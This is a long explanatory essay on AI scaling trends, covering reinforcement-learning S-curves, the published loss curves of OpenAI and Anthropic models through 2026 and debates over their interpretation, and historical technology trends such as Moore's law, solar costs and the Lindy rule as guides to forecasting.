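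R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that gives half the total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, and B is 1.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 23.6% |
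| C_mid | 40.0% |
| 10 × C_mid | 56.4% |
| 100 × C_mid | 59.6% |
| 1,000 × C_mid | 60.0% |

The second and third rows each gain 16 percentage points over the row before, while the fourth gains only 3. Someone who had seen only the first three rows could easily have expected gains of that size to continue.

Khatri and colleagues chose this curve because it fitted more reliably than a power law. They measured success on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) of each run. Far above C_mid, however, the S-curve resembles the pretraining law. The remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), which is a power law, and the ceiling corresponds to the irreducible loss.

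The ceiling is also specific to the model and training method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the study, reports that the researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. A large mixture-of-experts model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so pretraining a larger model can raise the level that reinforcement learning reaches.

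It's hard to tell from the early part of a run where the ceiling is, or whether the run will get near one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data with an average R² above 0.99. Their forecasts for mathematics and average scores were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, but those for coding and planning varied more. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss reached much further. The simpler law must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but this doesn't show how soon.

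Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes the main case for pessimism. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the improvement from reasoning. A later graph, covering o1 and its successor o3, fits this estimate: 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%.

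Ord compares this with the roughly hundredfold increases in pretraining compute between generations of GPT models. Other researchers have estimated that 1,000 times as much reasoning can substitute for one such increase. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as reasoning does, it would have to grow a millionfold to do the same.

Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute because they had used so little of it. If it starts at 1% of the pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original. A third makes it 11 times the original, and each tenfold increase after that raises the total almost tenfold. A graph from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.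 Ord concluded in November 2025 that another 10-fold or 100-fold increase might be possible, but that the period of growth with little added compute was nearly over.

Ord's point about cost is stronger than his exchange rate. The OpenAI models also differ in their data and training methods, and he had to infer from GPT-5's scores how much reinforcement learning it received. Equal gains in a contest score don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability. The exchange rate also describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, and Khatri's group found that a better method can raise the performance ceiling or reach it with less compute.

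Another objection is that the extra compute needed for long reasoning may be temporary. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them more directly. Some of the compute used for answering then also helps train the next model. How well this works over many rounds has to be tested across more than one generation of models.

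If Ord is right, further progress will depend more on longer reasoning, and the supply of compute for that is growing quickly. *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. At that pace, giving every task 100 times as much reasoning would take three years if the number of tasks stayed the same. It would take longer because the number of tasks is growing, and customers also have to pay for the extra reasoning each time.

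### Can one method take over from another?

A new method often advances quickly because it starts with little compute. Developers can multiply its share many times without noticeably increasing their total spending, as they did with reinforcement learning. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. By then another method may offer larger gains. Ord wrote that pretraining had stalled when reinforcement learning took over, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster again in early 2026.

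Progress can follow an almost straight line even though each method behind it levels off, if new methods keep arriving. Suppose a new method arrives every two years, each eventually contributes the same amount, and each follows a standard S-curve that takes 2.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of that contribution. The overall rate of progress then stays within about 6% of its average. Moore's law, the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, also depended on a succession of techniques.

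If the next method fails to arrive, there is very little sign of it beforehand in the smooth total. In the same example, removing one method cuts the rate of progress to less than a quarter of normal at the worst point. Two years earlier, progress is only about 10% slower than usual, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. A long record of successful replacements is some reason to expect another, but extrapolating the total assumes that each new method will arrive on time and be about as useful as the last.

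The methods also depend on one another. Reinforcement learning can reward success only if the model sometimes succeeds, so it would have achieved little with the small models of 2019. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may make more algorithms useful, since a method that looks marginal at one scale can be clearly better at a larger one. This is a reason for optimism while compute keeps growing. If that growth slows, developers may take longer to find the next method while also gaining less from the ones they have.

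## Did frontier progress stay smooth from 2022 to 2026?

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the largest developers were getting less than they had hoped from bigger pretraining runs. The reports centered on Orion, the OpenAI model that later became GPT-4.5. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk the next month he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall." Dario Amodei also expected scaling to continue, though he admitted that he was relying only on past experience.

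Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses, so outsiders can now check these statements against those figures rather than rumor.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it giant and expensive and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI said it would remove the model from its API in July because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well or better on many tasks.

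Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (late 2025) reports that many people took GPT-4.5's poor reception as confirmation that scaling was over. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in summer 2025 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, breaking the pattern of hundredfold jumps between generations.

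You's explanation was a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold jump would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to use about half of them for three months, when it also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason offered comparable gains for far less compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining still had a future, but would have to wait until labs had used up the easy gains from reasoning. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. This was at most slightly too cautious, since GPT-6 Astra came close to that figure in September 2026, and some of its compute may have gone into reinforcement learning.

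A shortage of chips would explain why OpenAI didn't train something much larger. But the skeptics may have been right that GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute should have allowed. A later OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.76 on the company's test code, so the irreducible loss on that code can't be higher than that. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.876, a reduction of at most a fifth of GPT-4o's reducible loss. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, 3.4 times as much compute would remove a fifth, and ten times as much would remove a third. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's compute, it did worse than the scaling curve predicts. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's compute, and an exponent fitted to ordinary text may not suit code.

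### Thirteen losses in four years

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, which are models as they stand after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures justified it. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) with two rough comparisons that thezvi read off the graph.

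| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| A model that produced major results in mathematics | 2026 | about 0.76 |

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. In the nine months after the break, it fell by more than it would have in five years at the earlier pace. The fit leaves out one internal model that OpenAI hadn't released. The speedup also depends on how one draws the lines, and METR puts it at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring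 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Progress in the early years was uneven, although the slope of 0.022 makes it look slow and steady. The loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss, but later models went back up to GPT-4o's level. So Sutskever was right that something had plateaued, at least at OpenAI.

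GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3 is within 0.002 of both, so these models probably share a base model or have very similar ones. If so, several of the 13 points are repeat measurements of old pretraining with new training on top. The plateau then mostly reflects how seldom OpenAI replaced its base model, rather than failed attempts to train a better one. It is weak evidence about what a larger base model would have achieved.

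Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Its values can't be compared with OpenAI's because the companies use different test text and divide it into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-character file is 300 nats. Its loss per token is 1.2 if it divides the file into 250 tokens, but 1.5 if it uses 200 longer tokens, even though its predictions are equally good.

The choice of units also changes the slopes. If the total error falls by 10% in a year, the first loss falls by 0.12 and the second by 0.15. But the ratio of a company's slope after a break to its slope before doesn't depend on the units, as long as the company keeps the same text and tokens throughout, so it's fair to ask whether both curves bend. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that part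 of the difference comes from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### What happened in February 2026?

The simplest reading, which OpenAI leans toward, is that pretraining research really did speed up and will continue at the new pace. According to overfeed.news, the company expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace and nearly three years at the old one, so a forecast depends almost entirely on which pace one assumes.

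gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that a one-time catch-up explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's reckoning, the best model of the year followed five or six months after Spud. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time to fix the pretraining problems, apply the delayed research, and use the chips that had accumulated in a few successively larger runs. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat."

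It deserves that status because it relies on events that people already knew about and explains why the bend is sharper at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which had no comparable stall to recover from. It also fits the order of the models, since GPT-5.5 only brought the loss back to about where GPT-4.5 had been a year earlier, and the large gains came after that. From GPT-4 to the end of 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slope before the break and about a quarter of the slope after it. If gw is right, this average is a better guide to the future than either line. But the explanation covers only OpenAI, so if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster too, something else contributed.

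AI systems may have sped up progress by helping with research. In November 2026, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of this speedup but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor (dprkay, *dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

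The timing makes AI help with research a poor explanation for the start of OpenAI's break. A base model ready around February 2026 must have entered training by late 2025, and the research behind it was older, from a time when AI agents were less useful. dprkay guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later training. AI help could matter more for the models that came afterward. If the break came from a backlog of research and chips, the slope should fall back in 2027 as the backlog runs out, but if AI systems are doing more and more of the research, it should hold or steepen.

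The next few data points may not clearly show whether progress has stayed smooth, because developers also choose to pause. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

#### Is the bend an artifact?

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Testing every model on the same passages makes the small size less of a problem, because an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together. Whether the passages resemble the text people care about matters more.

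The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison because OpenAI may not have corrected for it. If the newer tokenizer encodes the test code in 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units. Loss would then have fallen by about 0.05 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, in under three years, instead of staying flat. That decline would still be only about an eighth as fast as the one in 2026, and a tokenizer change in 2024 can't cause a bend in 2026.

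The growing share of code in training data is a more serious worry. Adding code to the mix lowers a model's loss on code, whether or not the model gets better at predicting anything else. Raschka, who takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, lists the share of code among the dull details that can produce such gains.

Ivanov found that downloadable models' losses on code and on web pages were strongly correlated. This evidence is indirect, but OpenAI's models have probably improved on ordinary text too. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same graph for web pages, with the loss per character instead of per token.

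#### Dates instead of compute

Even if the bend is real, it isn't a break in a scaling law. OpenAI's graph plots loss against the calendar, and Raschka writes that he would still love to see it with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Scaling laws relate loss to quantities such as training compute, not to dates. If a company trains no larger models for two years and then several in quick succession, its loss will stay flat and then fall sharply, even if every model fits the law exactly.

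A rough calculation suggests this could have happened. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponent, going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 would take about 12 times the compute if the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, and about 37 times if it's 0.6. Better methods that achieve the same loss with less compute could account for part of the increase. An increase of that size is plausible after two years in which OpenAI's base models hardly grew, so a sevenfold break in the trend over time may not require any break in the relation between loss and compute.

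Outsiders can't draw Raschka's graph, because their estimates of compute may be badly wrong. Faisal reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, far less than outsiders had estimated. If so, Anthropic's progress that year came more from better methods and less from larger runs than people had thought.

### The capability index broke elsewhere

The Epoch Capabilities Index moved differently from OpenAI's loss over the same period. Its growth sped up in 2024, when the loss was flat, and METR finds no break in it around February 2026, when the loss began to fall sharply.

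Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the 2024 break much as a scaling law should be tested. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They did this for the index, the length of software tasks that models can complete (on a logarithmic scale), a collection of mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML V2 benchmark.

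On the first three measures, the best predictor was two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But for any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the study doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating or has moved to a new constant pace.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could have gone undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

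In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after the first break and Anthropic after the second, so the record scores after each break came from a company that had already sped up.

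Suppose one company's scores rise by 8 points a year and then by 16, while a second company's rise by 9 points a year and then, starting a year or so later, by 18. The record speeds up once, by a factor of about two, and its pace barely changes when the second company takes the lead. Someone who looked only at the record would miss the second company's break, but looking only at that company might lead them to think that AI research had just begun to accelerate, when the company was repeating what its rival had done earlier. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break was simply large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year late. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 break, because agents were still too weak then, so it's odd to need them to explain such a similar one.

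The argument weakens METR's case for AI help but doesn't refute it, since two similar breaks can have different causes. The data are also too sparse to show the shape of the second break. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits about as well as a single change of slope. The ratio is 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks later. METR could publish very little of the underlying data, so outsiders can't determine the shape much more precisely. dprkay also suspects that the index produces straight lines by itself, because researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

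### Why the measures disagree

If lower loss makes models more capable, the index should have risen faster when loss began falling seven times as fast. Judging by the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 should have added about 40 points to the index, or roughly two and a half years of frontier progress at the usual rate.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note on December 5. They think models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how effectively they use many. A model that writes out its reasoning can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and none of this affects its loss. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own limits how much a model can write. According to Techkoll, the researchers say the balance between the two abilities in OpenAI's models has varied over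 time. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and the researchers offer this one only as a possible explanation.

This explanation accounts well for 2024 and 2025, when reasoning training improved the use of many tokens while the loss stayed flat. For 2026 it needs a second assumption. If prediction suddenly improved much faster while the index stayed on its trend line, gains from using many tokens must have shrunk at about the same time, and by about enough to offset the improvement. That would be a strange coincidence unless the two were connected. They may have been, since reinforcement learning was running out of cheap compute by then, as Ord had expected, and a company that gets less from one method has good reason to return to another. The estimate of 40 points may also be too high, since it comes from one pair of models.

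### How the forecasts did

After all this, some experts still thought scaling was near its limits. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its third report on November 10, 2026, twelve days before OpenAI published its losses. A panel of 12 experts led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford wrote the report. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarizes the panel's view that developers are running short of good new data and that the largest models have become too expensive to train. The panel thinks progress will now come mainly from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer. It also warned that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

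The panel's claim is mostly about inputs, so one company's falling loss doesn't refute it. Anthropic's modest use of compute even supports the part about better algorithms. But anyone who concluded that pretraining could bring little further improvement was wrong about 2026, as were those who drew the same conclusion from the 2024 reports. Those reports correctly described a stall at OpenAI but wrongly presented it as a permanent limit.

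Altman and Amodei did better, but not because pretraining kept improving as before. OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced for almost three years, but reasoning models made up for this so well that the company's scores rose faster than ever. Someone watching only the scores would not have noticed the stall or the recovery.

People who extrapolated in a straight line over time also made large errors by underestimating progress. Extending the index from before 2024 would have missed the gains from reasoning models, and extending OpenAI's loss from 2023–2025 would have missed the drop in 2026. The clearest breaks in these four years were accelerations, although discussions of whether a trend will break usually assume a slowdown.

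## How long do technological trends usually last?

A forecaster who doesn't know what drives a trend can still look at what happened to other long trends. Some exponential trends in technology have lasted more than fifty years. Others ended soon after people began to rely on them, and sometimes nobody noticed for years.

### Two trends on one chip

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly Moore's revised pace.

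For three decades, shrinking transistors also made chips much faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%, it switches about 1.4 times as fast. It also uses half the power in half the area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimeter than before. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose from 740,000 in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a factor of about 5,000.

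This stopped around 2005. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because low-voltage transistors leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, each shrink roughly doubles the heat per square millimeter. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors run at about 6 billion cycles per second. The old trend would have made them more than 100 times faster than in 2004.

Transistor counts kept rising, so a graph of them did not show that clock speed was about to stall. Dennard's rule left out leakage, which hardly matters at high voltages but grows quickly as the voltage falls, much as Kolmogorov's law of turbulence leaves out viscosity. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to build processors that do many calculations at once, which later turned out to suit neural networks. Computing kept improving, but extrapolations of clock speed were badly wrong.

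### Particle accelerators

In the 1950s the physicist M. Stanley Livingston plotted the record energies of particle accelerators and found exponential growth, and physicists have extended his plot ever since. Older machines fired one beam at a stationary target, while colliders smash two beams together, so physicists usually convert a collider's energy into the beam energy needed to produce equivalent collisions with a stationary target. On this measure, the record rose from about 10^6 electronvolts in 1932 to 1.7 × 10^15 at the American Tevatron in 1987, an average of a tenfold increase every six years for 55 years. Several designs sustained this growth in turn, as cyclotrons gave way to synchrotrons, and synchrotrons with stationary targets gave way to colliders.

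The current record holder, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, reaches about 10^17 electronvolts, so since 1987 the record has grown tenfold only about every 20 years. Faster growth was physically possible. The United States had begun building the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring 87 kilometers around that would have reached about 8 × 10^17. If it had opened around 2000, it would have been slightly above the old trend line. Congress canceled it in 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion and its estimated cost had passed $10 billion.

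For a given magnet strength, the maximum energy of a proton in a circular accelerator is proportional to the size of the ring, so each increase in energy cost more than the last. AI training runs also need larger budgets at each step. The accelerator trend suggests that such growth can end when funders lose interest, even if engineers know how to continue.

### Solar power and its forecasters

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82. Since 1980 it had fallen by about 10% a year.

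Solar costs fell much faster than most forecasters expected. According to pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023), almost 3,000 forecasts for 2010 to 2020 predicted an average fall of 2.6% a year, and the boldest predicted 6%. Over ten years, those rates would have cut costs by 23% and 46%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, or 80% in total.

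The International Energy Agency (IEA) made similar errors in projecting solar installations. Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart on which the agency's main scenario kept annual installations roughly constant. Each new edition updated the starting point to the latest, higher figure, then again projected little change. The 2018 edition projected a decline to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2024 the world installed about six times that much. The agency's 2025 outlook, quoted in *The Uncertainty Principle* (2025), includes a scenario that holds annual additions at about 540 gigawatts until 2035, after they rose tenfold from 2015 to 2024.

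In the IEA's defense, these scenarios show what would happen under particular policies and aren't meant as predictions. Although it repeatedly expected a slowdown too soon, the agency was right that growth must slow at some point. If additions kept rising tenfold every nine years, the world would install about 9,000 gigawatts in 2035, nearly the capacity of all its power plants in 2024.

Extrapolations of solar trends have also been wrong. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy production kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied roughly 9% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* found that official US forecasts since 1979 swung from optimistic to very pessimistic and back to optimistic.

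### The population that was going to become infinite

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a formula to 24 estimates of the world's population over about 2,000 years. With the constants that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports, it is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

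where N is the population and t is the year. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Here each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite in November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the paper allowed an error of five and a half years either way.

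| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

For three decades the forecast looked accurate, or even too low. In 1987 *Science* published a follow-up by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), world population did not fall behind the formula until around 1993.

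But the trend had broken much earlier. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.0% in 1977 and 2.7% in 1990. The real growth rate peaked in about 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and had fallen to about 1.8% by the late 1970s. The population was still above the curve only because it had started above it. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the break more than ten years sooner.

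The trend was also shorter than it seemed. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that a curve of this kind fits well from 1700 to 2000, but that growth before 1700 followed a different and much slower curve. So the trend was about 260 years old, not 2,000, when von Foerster extrapolated it. It ended because people chose to have fewer children, which his formula didn't allow for.

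### How forecast errors grow

These cases are famous partly because they turned out dramatically, so they aren't a fair sample. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for how costs fall, using data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with cost records spanning 10 to 39 years. The two most important formulas were a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power law in the total number of units ever produced. Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936 after studying airplanes.

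For each year in the data, the researchers fitted the formulas to earlier costs only and used them to predict later ones. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but predicted so badly that they dropped it. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 0.025 a year, which makes distant forecasts much less certain. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11.

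The two laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and a forecaster can use either law. If production then starts doubling only every four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 5% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 11%. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

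AI forecasters face the same ambiguity between time and compute for as long as training compute grows steadily.

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how far such forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, which changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. If a forecaster estimates the average change from m years of past changes and then predicts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

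(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the variance of the yearly shocks. The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated slope, which does more damage the longer the forecaster extends the line. These two terms are equal when τ = m. Beyond that point, when the forecast reaches further into the future than the record reaches into the past, most of the uncertainty is about the slope.

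To test the formula, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, using only five past changes for each. The errors grew with time much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because unusually good years tend to follow each other. After they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well. The table applies the corrected version to their figures for solar panels, which had 33 years of data, an average fall of about 10% a year, and yearly shocks of about 15%.

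| Years ahead | Middle forecast, as a share of the starting price | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 38% to 97% |
| 10 | 37% | 18% to 76% |
| 20 | 14% | 4% to 43% |

For 2024, eleven years after the forecast, the middle estimate works out to about $0.27 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from $0.06 to $1.20. Solar panels sold for about $0.07 a watt in the same dollars. The price fell much faster than the trend line but ended just within the range.

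Some of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their finding is probably the best general evidence that extrapolating a technological trend is reasonable. But they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to leave out. There was also some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, though few records were long enough to test this.

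### The Lindy rule

A forecaster with no model at all, and no collection of similar trends, can still use a trend's age. The Lindy rule, which takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians gathered, says that if something has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (a + x)

A trend that has lasted ten years has a 9% chance of ending within a year and a 50% chance of ending within ten.

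The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached this result on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed he had arrived at a random moment in its existence. If a is the wall's age and T is its total lifespan, the fraction already passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wall ends within x more years if T is less than a + x, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + x). The probability of this is 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x). Gott gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

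*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reviews Gott's later tests. Of 44 Broadway plays running when Gott's paper appeared in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% intervals. About 94% of the terms in office of 313 world leaders also ended within the intervals. But the intervals were extremely wide, with the remaining lifetime ranging from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that is from about two months to 273 years, which is too wide to be of much use even if the rule is right 95% of the time.

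Ord also derives the rule without assuming a random moment. Suppose that a trend has the same risk r of ending each year, but nobody knows what r is, and every value from zero up to some maximum R is equally likely. If r were known, the chance of surviving t years would be e^(−rt). Averaging over the possible values of r gives

(1 − e^(−Rt)) / (Rt)

which is close to 1/(Rt) once Rt is large. The chance that something which has lasted a years will last x more is the ratio of this quantity at a + x to its value at a, or a/(a + x). The chance of ending is again x/(a + x).

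In this derivation, a trend's survival is evidence that its risk of ending was low all along, not that the risk fell with age. The rule therefore works in the long run only if the risk might be very close to zero. Suppose instead that 1,000 trends each have a 10% chance of ending every year. After 20 years about 120 are left, and those are the ones that people write about. The Lindy rule gives each survivor a 5% chance of ending within a year, when the true chance is 10%, and a 50% chance of ending within 20 years, when the true chance is 88%.

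### Will the S-curves arrive in time?

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the Lindy rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He was answering people who dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve. He agrees, but argues that this doesn't help predict when the change will happen.

Alexander would rather model what drives the trend. For example, one could have predicted the plateau in airspeed records by working out how fast the last type of engine could go and whether anyone would pay for a successor. (The record has stood at about 3,500 kilometers an hour since 1976.) Without such a model, he would use the Lindy rule. The era of scaling began in about 2019, so it was seven years old, and he puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

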